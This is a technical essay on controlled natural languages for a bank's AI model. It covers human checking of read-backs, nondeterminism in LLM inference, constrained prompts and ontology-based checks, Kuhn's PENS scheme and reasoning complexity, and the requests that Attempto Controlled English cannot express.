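The system can show the customer the command in controlled English and ask whether it is right. In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) measured how well this works for commands to a digital assistant. They took 100 translations in which the model's confidence was below 60%, and 67 of these translations were wrong. A second model turned each command back into English. Three crowd workers then compared each paraphrase with the original request, and a majority vote decided whether the two meant the same.

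The workers accepted 31 of the 33 correct commands, but they also accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones, so they caught only 45% of the errors. The table compares this with other ways of handling the same 100 translations:

| Policy | Correct commands run | Wrong commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 33 | 67 |
| Refuse below 40% confidence | 16 | 16 |
| Run what the workers accept | 31 | 37 |
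| Translate each accepted paraphrase again and run the result | 40 | 28 |

Refusal prevented the most errors but also blocked about half of the correct commands. The last policy did better than simple acceptance because the paraphrase was often cleaner than the original request, without typing errors.

If the bank's customers also caught 45% of errors, 165 of the 300 wrong commands in 10,000 would still run. The rate at a bank could differ from the study's. Customers may catch more errors because the study's workers were checking other people's requests, and customers may know better what they meant. They may also catch fewer. Two-thirds of the commands in the study were wrong, which gave the workers reason to look closely, while a customer who finds 97 read-backs in 100 correct may stop reading them.

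Workers missed some errors because the second model described a command inaccurately or gave two different commands paraphrases with the same meaning. A closed language avoids this problem if ordinary software writes the read-back from templates. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a reasoning tool in which a model proposes a formal statement and templates produce the English that the user sees. At the bank, each command would have its own fixed sentence, but the customer would still need to notice if that sentence said 50 instead of 15. A dropped condition is probably harder to notice, because every word in "Transfer 50 pounds from the current account to Maya" matches something she wrote.

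Research on database queries suggests that people find more errors when they check one part at a time. In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026) asked 20 students who knew the query language SQL to judge whether generated queries correctly answered given questions. The students caught 36% of the errors when they checked whole queries, and 91% when the queries were divided into blocks, each with its own small question. They rejected no correct query when checking blocks. Each student checked only one query each way, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In an experiment in *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023), four software engineers judged 67% of queries correctly when they saw a step-by-step plan, compared with 34% when they saw SQL. The bank's commands are far shorter than these queries, but the bank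 could still show the amount, the account and the payee on separate lines, each with its own confirmation.

Users who spot an error also need a way to correct it. Most participants in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found that explanations helped them identify the wrong part of a query, but half found that they didn't help them repair it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which interactive repair tools were no faster or more accurate than editing the SQL by hand. A bank customer can repair a command more easily by changing one slot in a menu, but this amounts to switching to direct entry.

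### Asking a question

Clarifying questions work best for preventing silent guesses, where the model fills in a detail the user left out. If the model is allowed to leave a slot empty, the software can ask "Which card?" and offer the two choices, and the answer needs no further translation. *Toward Code Generation* (2021), a survey of semantic parsing, recommends such questions to fill gaps in incomplete requests, but it gives no figures for how many errors they prevent. They can't help if the model fills the gap without marking it as uncertain.

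Asking users to choose between whole commands may do little to improve accuracy. In Shin and colleagues' calendar tests, the right answer was among the model's five best candidates 98% of the time, but users would still have to recognise it. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme had people choose from lists of paraphrases, their choices corrected five wrong commands and spoiled four correct ones. Many of the options looked like rewordings of each other, although the commands behind them differed. The bank's questions should therefore offer values for a single slot, such as two cards with different names, which are much easier to tell apart.

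## Does the restriction make the interaction deterministic?

A process is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. For the bank's assistant, that could mean any of four things:

- The same text always gets the same parse.
- The same text always gets the same output from a language model.
- Different wordings of one request always get the same command.
- The same command always has the same effect.

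| Property | Direct entry | Translated entry |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, same parse | Yes | Yes for the command, but no parser reads the customer's own words |
| Same text, same model output | No model is involved | Not secured by the closed language |
| Different wordings, same command | Only for wordings the designer has listed | Often, but without a guarantee |
| Same command, same effect | Only if the account is in the same state | Only if the account is in the same state |

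A parser such as ACE's interprets a sentence the same way every time. With direct entry, where users write the controlled language themselves, no other interpretation is needed, but the parser rejects most alternative wordings. For example, "Pay Maya 50 pounds" fails unless the designer has listed "pay" as a synonym for "transfer". With translated entry, where a model converts the request into the controlled language, users can write "pay", "send" or "give". However, the parser receives only the command the model writes, so it can't make the model's choice of command more consistent.

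In either design, the effect of a command depends on more than its wording. "Transfer 50 pounds from the current account to Maya" may work on Monday but fail on Tuesday because the account is empty. The designer can only ensure that the same command has the same effect when the account is in the same state. Ordinary software can guarantee this, but the designer would lose that guarantee by passing a command such as "Summarise my transactions" back to a model.

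### Why a model varies at temperature zero

Software usually picks each next token partly at random, using the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time. At higher temperatures, a developer can fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed removes only the variation from these choices, because the probabilities themselves can differ between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that small differences in probability can also change which tokens the software samples at temperatures above zero.

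The probabilities differ because of rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

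Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause is the way servers group requests from different users into batches. In a large batch, each core of the graphics chip (GPU) can do all the additions for one request. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so the bank's customer can send the same message twice and get different probabilities because the server was busier the second time. A common explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results in that order. The lab considers this incomplete. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

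Thinking Machines Lab makes the calculation batch-invariant, so that the order of additions for one request stays the same whatever the batch size. Only three operations in the model need to change, since the others don't add up long lists of numbers. According to a 2026 article by Morph, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs with the ordinary software, but all 1,000 outputs matched with the batch-invariant version. A summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's forum reports that the change increased the time for one test task from 26 seconds to 42.

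The remedy makes the output repeatable on a given GPU with given software, but changing either can still alter the output. It also does not ensure that different wordings of the same request produce the same output, because "Freeze my card" and "Please freeze my card" are different inputs.

### How often the output changes

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects a model's most probable next token. They ran fixed texts through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and compared the results at 32,640 points. The token changed at 62 of them, or 0.19%. When they ran each text alone a second time, nothing changed. A bank that ran its own model and processed one request at a time would therefore avoid this source of variation, but it would use its hardware much less efficiently.

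All 62 changes occurred where the two leading tokens were almost tied, with a logit gap (the difference between their scores before conversion to probabilities) below 0.05. In a choice between two tokens, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to probabilities of 51.2% and 48.8%. Only 4.3% of the points had a gap below 0.05, and about one in 23 of those changed.

The number format also matters. In a separate comparison on the same model, the most probable token changed at 45 points with the format used above and at 320 with bfloat16, a coarser format that is common in practice. It did not change at any point with a 32-bit format, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation. With bfloat16, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap were no larger than 0.375, so a choice as uneven as 59% to 41% could still flip occasionally.

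Testing can miss this variation. In one set-up, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no variation with 512-token texts at any batch size they tried. With 384-token texts, the gap shifted at about 54% of points in batches of 8 or 16, and at none in batches of 32. A bank that tested only 512-token inputs could conclude that its assistant was deterministic and then see it vary on shorter ones.

Rare token changes accumulate over a long answer because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token depending on whether the problem was run alone or in a batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reduced this to 38.1% by training the model to widen the gap between its two most likely tokens, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. These percentages include answers that differ in wording but reach the same final number. *Understanding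 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the differences can affect accuracy too, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic, cites tests in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

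### Which changes reach the bank's command

With constrained decoding, a command can vary only where the grammar allows a choice, whereas a free-text reply can vary in any word. "Transfer 50 pounds from the current account to Maya" contains four choices: the type of command, the amount, the account and the payee. The grammar fixes the other words, such as "pounds from the".

With a closed language, the model can also write different text before the command and still produce the same command. If it reasons in free text first, it might write "The customer owes Maya money" in one run and "This is a payment to a saved payee" in another. If both runs end in the same transfer command, the bank does the same thing and the customer sees no difference. The command changes only if the reasoning leads the model to a different choice. Free reasoning before a constrained answer may improve accuracy, as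 the previous section explained, but it also adds many tokens at which rounding differences can make the runs diverge.

Requests near the border between two commands remain unstable. Suppose the model gives the deciding word in each of these requests the following probabilities:

| The customer writes | Leading choice | Runner-up | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send Maya the fifty quid I owe her, from my current account" | Current account, 99% | Savings account, 1% | The same command every time |
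| "Freeze my card" | Credit card, 51% | Debit card, 49% | Could change with the load on the server |
| "How did my current account do in May?" | List its transactions, 50.5% | Show its balance, 49.5% | Could change with the load on the server |

Ordinary sampling would pick the runner-up in about 1 run in 100 for the first request and in nearly half of the runs for the other two. Temperature zero removes most of this variation, but when two outputs are nearly tied, either can still be chosen. The closed language can even make the difference between results more visible. A small change in a free-text reply might replace "card" with "bank card", whereas a small change in the closed language freezes a different card.

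In Wessner and colleagues' repeated runs on access rules, described in the previous section, GPT-4.1 was far more consistent when the message named the person and the server than when it only hinted at what was needed.

Batch-invariant software would make the assistant choose the same card every time, though possibly the wrong one. The bank's testers could then reproduce the error and correct it. For the customer, it would be better if the assistant asked "Which card?" whenever the gap between the two leading choices fell below a threshold. A request close to the threshold might get a question one day and not the next, but that is much less serious than freezing a different card.

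### Controlled prompts that a model still interprets

CNL-P, a prompt language from Xing and colleagues, restricts the model's input rather than the commands it outputs. A CNL-P prompt has labelled sections for the model's role, its constraints, data types, variables and the sequence of steps. A step can be a request for user input, a call to a named function, a message to display or an instruction to the model in ordinary words.

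A checking tool, or linter, looks for errors in the prompt before anyone runs it. It first divides the prompt into its parts, and a program then checks, for example, that every value passed to a function has the right type. The program is deterministic, but the division into parts is only partly so, because Xing and colleagues found the section with the steps too difficult for a conventional parser and used a language model to analyse it. Even identical text is therefore guaranteed the same parse only in some sections of a CNL-P prompt.

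The researchers ran three experiments:

1. They converted 93 prompts from a popular public collection into CNL-P and into two simpler template styles. GPT-4o scored all of the results, and six people scored a sample of 30 prompts in each style. CNL-P did best on how well it divided a prompt into modules and how easily someone could modify it. The two people without technical backgrounds found it harder to read.
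2. They gave five models six classification tasks, with 50 examples each, and wrote the instructions in ordinary English, CNL-P and the two template styles. Accuracy with CNL-P was about the same as with ordinary English.
3. They created 47 faulty prompts. The linter identified the error and its location in all 47, and GPT-4o did so in 36. In one case GPT-4o repeatedly missed that a user's region was "JP", although the function accepted only five other countries.

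None of these experiments ran the same prompt repeatedly to check whether the answers agreed, so they don't support the paper's statement that CNL-P makes outputs more consistent. The classification results show that models can follow the notation without training, and the linter results show that a program finds certain errors more reliably than a model does. Both findings are useful to someone who maintains long prompts.

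Two of the paper's examples show why a well-formed prompt can't make the result deterministic. One contains the step "Generate SVG code for the requested image", where SVG is a text format for drawings. The linter can check that the result goes into a text variable, but the drawing comes from the model, whose output is subject to the same sampling and rounding as with any other prompt. In the other, a user asked a do-it-yourself expert for help with an outdoor seating area, and the automatic conversion turned the request into a step that displays the words "I need help on creating an outdoor seating area". An assistant following this step literally would show the user her own question. Xing and colleagues attribute this conversion's low scores to the lack of detail in the original prompt.

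A regular format may still make a model's behaviour more consistent, if it removes ambiguities that different runs would resolve differently. But small changes of format can also affect a model's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. Xing and colleagues cite earlier work in which writing "Passage" and "Answer" in capital letters altered accuracy. The bank would therefore have to measure consistency, and measure it again for each new model.

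### Scripts and checks around a model

Another approach lets users word their requests freely but fixes the procedure for handling them. Older virtual assistants used frames, which list the information a task needs. The assistant asked for whatever was missing, and a programmer's script determined what happened next. In *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose a scripting language to apply this idea to language models. The script would control what the model receives, what form its answer must take and what happens after an error. They acknowledge the similarity to older assistants but expect current models to understand users much better. They have not yet tested the proposal in experiments, though the companies behind GPT and Gemini already let developers require answers in a given data format.

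At the bank, such a script could read every transfer back to the customer and wait for her approval before sending the money. The model might fill the payee slot differently in two runs, but it couldn't skip the approval. The order of the steps would be deterministic even though the values in the slots were not.

*Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which the checks come from an ontology. The task was to turn 30 chemistry papers into database entries. A model first converted the ontology into tools, small programs that each create one kind of entry and check it against the ontology's rules. A second set of models then read the papers and could add entries only through these tools.

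One paper described a mixture as "heated at 120 C". The agent submitted the unit as "C", and the tool rejected it and listed the permitted values, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent then submitted "degree Celsius", which the tool accepted. The database therefore stores different authors' ways of writing the unit as one value, much as "quid" and "pounds" produce the same transfer command.

The researchers compared the database with 6,705 items extracted by hand. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of its entries that were right with the share of the expected items it found, was 0.826 out of 1. For the steps of each chemical procedure, it scored 0.843 with the checks and 0.572 without them. The scores for the other three kinds of information hardly changed. Steps probably benefited most because they have to be complete and correctly numbered, which a program can check. The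 researchers removed the checks and the error messages together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The tools could not check whether an entry matched the paper it came from. Of the 6,414 items the system produced, 999 were wrong, or about 16%. The chemicals it listed as used in a reaction were all correct, but it found only 393 of 675. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero for tool calls to reduce variation, but they measured accuracy, not agreement between repeated runs. The checks are deterministic once the model has written the tools, but they didn't test what happens if the ontology changes and the model has to write the tools again.

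### Agents that are deterministic once the model's answers are fixed

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, specifies where uncertainty remains in such a system. In his design, Agentic Redux, a human expert writes an ontology of the subject, and a model uses it to derive the agents' roles and a list of invariants, which are rules that must always hold. Each agent can access only the data it needs and can only propose changes. A program called the meta-agent can access all the data, computes the result of each proposed change, and applies the change only if every invariant would still hold.

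The meta-agent catches conflicts that checks on single commands miss. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it, and neither agent can see this from its own data. The meta-agent handles one proposal at a time, so it approves whichever comes first and rejects the other.

Sterling developed the design for medical billing, where the same order can be covered on one day and not on another. In his example, a patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive drug test is entitled to three detailed laboratory tests in 90 days. He has one on 23 March, and it is negative. On 26 March a simpler test detects opioids, and his clinic orders a second detailed test to confirm the result. The positive result moves him into a group allowed only one detailed test every seven days,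 so the second test isn't covered. A billing agent with three-day-old information would approve it.

To prove anything about such a system, Sterling has to deal with the fact that models give unpredictable answers. He collects everything unpredictable into a single sequence, the oracle trace, written ω. It contains every answer from a model, every result from an outside tool, every decision by a human supervisor, the times of events and the order in which the agents act. For a program e₀ and a starting state s₀, there is then exactly one possible course of events:

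Exec(e₀, s₀, ω)

With the same program, starting state and trace ω, the system does the same thing every time. But nobody knows ω in advance. If a model gives a different answer tomorrow, ω will be different, and the system may do something else. The system's behavior is therefore still uncertain, but the uncertainty can come only from ω.

Sterling's main theorem is that if the invariants hold at the start, no sequence of answers can lead the meta-agent to a state that breaks them, even if a model makes things up or an attacker controls it. The guarantee for the bank's closed language also holds whatever the model outputs, but it covers only single commands, while Sterling's also covers the state of the whole system. The bank could use this to enforce a daily limit on transfers. However, a human supervisor can overrule the invariants, and the guarantee doesn't enforce the real policy if the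 invariants don't match it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system gets anything done, because rejecting every proposal would preserve the invariants too.

The meta-agent records each decision in a log that nobody can edit. The log contains every approved action and its time, so an auditor can reconstruct how the data changed without needing the model to repeat its answers. But if the bank's model interprets "Freeze my card" as the credit card one day and the debit card the next, the system will freeze a different card each time without breaking any invariant, and the log will show both decisions correctly.

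## Which meanings does a closed language lose?

The validator rejects "Freeze both my cards" because it is not one of the bank's 7,541 permitted requests, but two permitted commands have the same effect. It also rejects "Send Maya the usual", which takes the customer more work to replace because she has to look up what she usually sends and ask for that amount. The third rejected request, "Why did that shop charge me twice?", can't be replaced by any series of permitted commands.

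### Kuhn's four scales

Kuhn's PENS scheme rates languages from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. English scores P1E5N5S1 because it is imprecise, can express anything, is entirely natural, and is too complex for anyone to describe completely. Propositional logic, which only joins whole statements with words such as "and" and "not", is at the opposite extreme on all four, with P5E1N1S5.

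Precision is the degree to which a text alone determines its meaning. In precision classes 4 and 5, a program can always convert the text into logic. In class 5, the language's definition also determines which conclusions follow. In naturalness class 4, single sentences read like ordinary English, but longer texts sound clumsy. Simplicity depends on the length of a complete description of the language, which is one page for class 5, up to ten pages for class 4 and more than ten for class 3. Languages in simplicity classes 1 and 2 can't be completely described.

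For expressiveness, Kuhn applies five tests. The examples here are from banking:

1. Can the language generalise over individuals? ("Every account has an owner.")
2. Can it relate two or more things? ("Maya owns the account.")
3. Does it have general if-then rules that can cover several things at once? ("If a person owns an account and the account has a card, then the person can use the card.")
4. Does it have negation?
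5. Can it generalise over properties and relations themselves? ("Whatever is true of the current account is true of the savings account.")

A language is in class 1 if it fails either of the first two tests, class 2 if it passes both, class 3 if it passes the first four, and class 4 if it passes all five. Class 5 is for languages that can express anything two people can communicate.

| Language | Class | What it contains |
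|---|---|---|
| English | P1E5N5S1 | Everything |
| ACE | P4E3N4S3 | Roughly first-order logic, in English sentences |
| E2V | P5E2N4S4 | Sentences that need only two logical variables |
| US air traffic control phraseology | P2E1N3S2 | More than 300 fixed sentence patterns |
| The bank's four commands | P5E1N4S5 | 7,541 requests |

The last row applies Kuhn's criteria to the bank. ACE misses the top class for precision because reasoning about plurals and modal verbs requires extra axioms that the language doesn't fix. E2V has 15 grammar rules and permits sentences such as "Every artist who employs a carpenter despises every beekeeper who admires him". Because E2V allows only two variables, "him" has to refer to the artist. If it referred to the carpenter, the sentence would relate three people at once.

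The bank's commands are in the same class as what Kuhn calls Sowa's syllogisms, a language of patterns such as "Every A is a B" and "No A is a B", though the two languages have no sentence in common. The syllogisms can generalise but can't relate two things, while the bank's commands relate an amount, an account and a payee but can't generalise. Kuhn warns that the scores describe languages and do not rank them, and that a language with a higher expressiveness score may still be unable to express something that a lower-scoring one can. He also left out types of speech act, such as questions and commands, which matter a great deal to an assistant.

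### Do precise languages have to be less expressive?

Among the 100 languages, the more precise ones tend to be simpler and less expressive. Precision has a rank correlation of +0.90 with simplicity and −0.66 with expressiveness, where −1 would mean that every gain in precision came with a loss in expressiveness. Expressiveness and simplicity correlate at −0.82.

These figures describe what designers have built, mostly for two purposes. Companies wanted manuals that foreign mechanics could read, so they kept nearly all of English and restricted its style. Academics wanted text that a program could turn into logic, so they started from a small grammar. More than 20 of the languages descend directly or indirectly from Basic English, so they are not independent of each other.

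Much of the correlation in Kuhn's table of classes comes from this split. Forty-one languages have the full expressiveness of English, and all are in the two lowest classes for precision. Among the other 59, average expressiveness is 1.0 in precision class 2, 2.6 in class 3, 1.9 in class 4 and 2.3 in class 5, so it does not fall steadily as precision rises. Formalized-English, a language for recording knowledge, scores 5 for precision and 4 for expressiveness, although it looks less natural than ACE. Air traffic phraseology scores low on both. A designer who accepts a restricted language can therefore often make it more expressive without making it less precise. But Kuhn found no language with the full expressiveness of English that a program could interpret reliably.

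### What each construction costs a reasoning program

Logic does impose a trade-off concerning the work a program must do after parsing the text. A set of sentences is satisfiable if they could all be true together. A program that can test satisfiability can find contradictions in a set of rules. It can also test whether a conclusion follows from them by adding the conclusion's negation and looking for a contradiction.

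Ian Pratt-Hartmann, who designed E2V, studied how this test gets harder as a small part of English gains new constructions. The results below come from his work, as reported in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022), *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* and *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025). Each row starts from the syllogisms, which use "every", "some" and "no".

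| Added constructions | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive verbs | Every customer owns some account | Polynomial time |
| Relative clauses | Every customer who is a student is a saver | Polynomial time |
| Relative clauses with "not" | Every customer who is not a student is a saver | NP-complete |
| Transitive verbs and relative clauses | Every customer who owns some account trusts some clerk | EXPTIME-complete |
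| Those and limited pronouns, as in E2V | Every customer who employs some clerk trusts every banker who admires him | NEXPTIME-complete |

When a problem can be solved in polynomial time, doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by at most a fixed factor. For NP-complete problems, the time taken by every known method can grow exponentially with the length of the text. EXPTIME-complete problems provably require exponential time in the worst case. For NEXPTIME-complete problems, the program may have to search through possible situations that are exponentially large.

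Allowing both transitive verbs and relative clauses takes much more computation than allowing either alone. A transitive verb lets a sentence require another individual to exist, such as a clerk. A relative clause can make that clerk's description trigger a further requirement, and so on, so a short text can force the program to consider a very large number of individuals.

E2V is still decidable, meaning that a program will always reach an answer eventually. Full first-order logic, into which ACE translates, is undecidable. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can give the right answer for every set of first-order sentences. Pratt-Hartmann (2017) notes in *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for Two-Variable, First-Order Logic with one Transitive Relation* that even two-variable logic becomes undecidable with one built-in transitive relation, such as "is earlier than", and one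 built-in equivalence relation, such as "has the same owner as".

None of this affects the bank's validator, which only checks whether a command is on the list. ACE's parser can also translate a sentence without reasoning about it. The difficulty of reasoning matters if customers can leave standing rules, such as "Always pay the rent on the first" and "Never let the current account fall below 200 pounds", and the bank wants to check whether those rules can conflict. Even then, the results describe the worst case over texts of any length. With three accounts, five payees and whole amounts up to a fixed limit, a program could in principle check every situation, though the number of situations grows quickly as the rules cover more days.

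### What the bank's customer can no longer say

Kuhn separates inconvenience from loss using a criterion that Felleisen proposed for programming languages in 1991. A construction adds expressiveness if removing it would require "a global reorganization of the entire program". By this test, "both" adds no expressiveness to the bank's language, because the customer can replace "Freeze both my cards" with two commands and leave everything else unchanged. The loss is larger if removing a construction means rewriting sentences that never used it, even though the meaning can still be expressed in principle.

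The table applies this to requests a bank customer might make. The ACE column assumes that the lexicon contains the necessary words. The construction rules come from the *ACE 6.7 Syntax Report*.

| Loss | Request | ACE | The four commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "Order a new card" | Yes | No |
| Conditions | "Pay Maya 50 pounds if my salary has arrived" | As a rule, not as a command | No |
| Exceptions | "Freeze every card except the debit card" | Yes, reworded | Yes, by naming the other card |
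| Quantity by description | "Send Maya whatever is left after rent" | Yes, with arithmetic | Only if the customer does the sum |
| Time | "Pay Maya after my salary arrives" | By adding times to the sentences | No |
| Modality | "You may pay Maya up to 100 pounds" | Accepted, but without a fixed meaning | No |
| Vagueness | "Put a bit aside" | No | No |
| Shared context | "Send Maya the usual" | No | No |
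| Indirect requests | "I've lost my wallet" | As a fact, not as a request | No |
| Reasons | "Why did that shop charge me twice?" | No | No |
| Open-ended text | "Write Maya an apology" | The task, but not what counts as doing it | No |

#### Words and structure

Missing words are ACE's smallest problem, because its lexicon is open. ACE translates "Assistant, order a replacement-card!" into a logical form even if the bank has no software for ordering cards. In the bank's language, a word is missing because the operation is missing, and the customer at least learns this from the validator.

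Sentence structure causes more trouble. In ACE, "if ... then" joins only statements, so the customer has to rewrite a conditional command as a rule about what the assistant must do. The published grammar also attaches "not" only to finite verbs, so it has no rule for "Don't pay the gym". The customer has to write "It is necessary that Assistant does not pay Gym". ACE has no "unless" or "except", but relative clauses can express many exceptions, as in "Assistant, freeze every card that is not a debit-card!"

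ACE is better at describing quantities. It has variables and arithmetic, and the parser passes expressions to other software to calculate. In *Reasoning in Attempto Controlled English* (2021), Fuchs gives ACE's reasoning program, RACE, the example of a bank account with 1,000 in capital, 0.5% interest and a yearly fee of 12. Given the question "What is the balance of the account?" and a period of ten years, RACE calculates 930.05 with a formula that the customer or someone else has to supply in the text.

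#### Time and modality

ACE verbs have only the present tense. The closed list of function words has no "will" or "would", and no "before" or "until" to join two clauses. In the same year, Fuchs's *The Law of Inertia and the Frame Problem in Attempto Controlled English* showed how to work around this by naming moments. In one example, somebody opens a closed bottle of wine, waits a moment and then pours, which should fill an empty glass. The ACE version takes five sentences. The first names the starting moment T0 and describes the glass and the bottle at that moment.

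Even five sentences are not enough, because they don't rule out the bottle closing again while the drinker waits, which would leave the glass empty. Fuchs has to add the principle that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they have changed. Writing this principle in ACE would require a separate rule for each kind of state, such as being asleep or being open. He instead built general versions of the rule into RACE. The bank would need the same assumption to infer that a card frozen on Monday is still frozen on Tuesday.

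Tense adds expressiveness by Felleisen's test, because without it, a writer who wants to mention one past event must also add times to other sentences so that a program can determine which facts held at the same time. Naming the day with a proper name does not solve the problem. "Assistant, pay Maya on Friday!" is acceptable ACE, but a proper name in ACE always denotes the same individual, so this Friday and next Friday would be the same day.

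A system can accept a grammatical form but lose its meaning, as another controlled language, CELT, does with the past tense. *An English to Logic Translator for Ontology-Based Knowledge Representation Languages*, by Pease and Murray, describes a translator that handles only present-tense verbs and singular nouns. It accepts "Henry the Eighth ruled England" by first converting "ruled" to "rules". If a bank's software did this, it would treat "My salary arrived" and "My salary arrives" as the same statement.

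ACE has "can" and "must", but permission is harder to express. The parser accepts "may" and "should", but Fuchs and colleagues don't define a general meaning for either, so each application has to supply its own. ACE also lacks "would", so a customer can't directly ask "Would I have enough for rent if I paid Maya today?" The customer would have to describe the imagined payment and its consequences as rules, and make sure the software did not treat the payment as real.

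#### Vagueness and shared context

"A bit" doesn't mean any particular amount, but most people would agree that a penny is too little and the whole balance too much. The nearest ACE version, "Assistant, transfer some money to the savings-account!", is precise. It requires only that the assistant transfer some money, so a penny or the whole balance would satisfy it. ACE also accepts adjectives such as "small", but the parser has no definition of them. A programmer could define "small" as less than 20 pounds, but then the word would no longer be vague.

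The meaning of "the usual" depends on what the customer and the bank both know about earlier payments. ACE can refer back only to something in the text, so "the usual-amount" would be a new amount about which the program has no other information. ACE also lacks "I" and "my", so the customer has to refer to herself by name. The bank's four commands don't need these words, because the login already establishes whose accounts and cards they concern.

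Under translated entry, she can still write "a bit" or "the usual" to the language model. But the closed language cannot record her vagueness, so the model has to choose a number or ask her for one. If she sent Maya 50 pounds last week and 40 pounds in each of the five weeks before that, either amount could be "the usual", and a command to send either one is valid.

#### Indirect requests, reasons and open-ended text

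A customer who writes "I've lost my wallet" probably wants her cards frozen. In ACE, she could write "Anna loses her own wallet", which only reports an event. If someone has also written a rule that the assistant must freeze the cards of any customer who loses her wallet, a program can infer what to do. Without that rule, the program stores the fact and does nothing. "Can Assistant freeze a card?" is a question about ability in ACE, so the program can correctly answer "yes" without freezing the card.

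A user can't ask in ACE for the reason behind the double charge, because its question words include "how", "where" and "when" but not "why". ACE also has no "because". Two separate sentences could state that Anna left her card in a taxi and that the assistant must freeze it, but not that the first is the reason for the second. Knowing the reason can affect what the assistant should do next, since it no longer applies if the taxi driver returns the card.

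The customer can dictate "Sorry this is late" as a quoted string. She can also write "Assistant, write an apology to Maya!", but any apology would satisfy its logical form. Whether the apology should be funny or formal, and whether it should mention the money, depends on what Anna and Maya would think of it. The bug-fixing agent's typed values had a similar limit.

### One request in ACE

Suppose Anna writes:

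> When my salary arrives, pay my rent and move anything left above 200 pounds into savings.

Her rent is 450 pounds. An ACE version needs three sentences:

> Anna has a current-account C and a savings-account S.
>
> If a salary of Anna arrives at a time T1 then Assistant must pay 450 to Landlord at T1.
>
> If a salary of Anna arrives at a time T2 and C has a balance B at T2 and B > 650 then Assistant must transfer B - 650 to S at T2.

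The ACE version turns sixteen words into about sixty words and symbols. It is no longer in the first person, and Anna's command has become two statements about what the assistant must do. The currency is missing because ACE allows a number before "pounds" but not an expression such as "B - 650". The software has to know that all amounts are in pounds, and also that B is the balance after the salary arrives but before the rent goes out.

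Several decisions that she left to common sense are now explicit. The rules apply to every salary, although she may have meant only this month's. They apply whether or not the current account holds enough for the rent, which may not be what she wants. Someone also had to add 450 and 200 to get 650. If the rent rises to 500 pounds, she has to change both the rent rule and the savings rule, because nothing in the text connects them.

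She could avoid the fixed total by naming a later time, T3, after the rent has gone out, and transferring whatever exceeds 200 pounds then. The rules would also have to establish that the rent payment reduces the balance by 450 pounds and that nothing else changes it in between. If she later decided to start next month, or to skip December, both rules would need another condition, whereas in English she would add "starting next month" once.

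With the bank's four commands, she would have to wait for the salary, ask for the balance, do the subtraction and make two transfers. Her landlord and her savings account would have to be among her five saved payees, and a surplus of more than 500 pounds would require a further transfer. She could still get the result, but she would be doing the work she wanted to delegate.

### Can the designer add what is missing?

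One could reply that a vocabulary doesn't have to stay fixed. *Controlled English* contrasts COBOL, whose built-in concepts concern only the computer, with ACE, in which only the function words are predefined. If customers often want to cancel direct debits, the bank can add a command for that.

*Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (Gordon and Matskevich, 2023) makes the strongest case for extending the language. Its system lets users write mathematical claims in English inside Lean, a proof checker. Each word has a lexicon entry that gives its grammatical role and its meaning in logic. For "four is even", the entry for "four" supplies the number 4, the entry for "even" supplies a property, and the entry for "is" applies the property to the number. Libraries can add entries for new words, and developers can add grammatical constructions. The system records how it interpreted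 each word so that someone can audit the result. Gordon and Matskevich translated a small sample of specifications from a textbook on verified programs, and all of them worked with a modest lexicon and minor rewording.

This works well in mathematics because "even number" already has an exact definition. The bank can similarly add "cancel" once it has software that cancels direct debits. It cannot add "the usual" this way. It could introduce "Repeat the last transfer to *payee*", which would be useful but captures only one of the things customers mean by "the usual". Adding sentence patterns does not necessarily add structure. Air traffic phraseology has more than 300 patterns but is still in Kuhn's lowest class for expressiveness.

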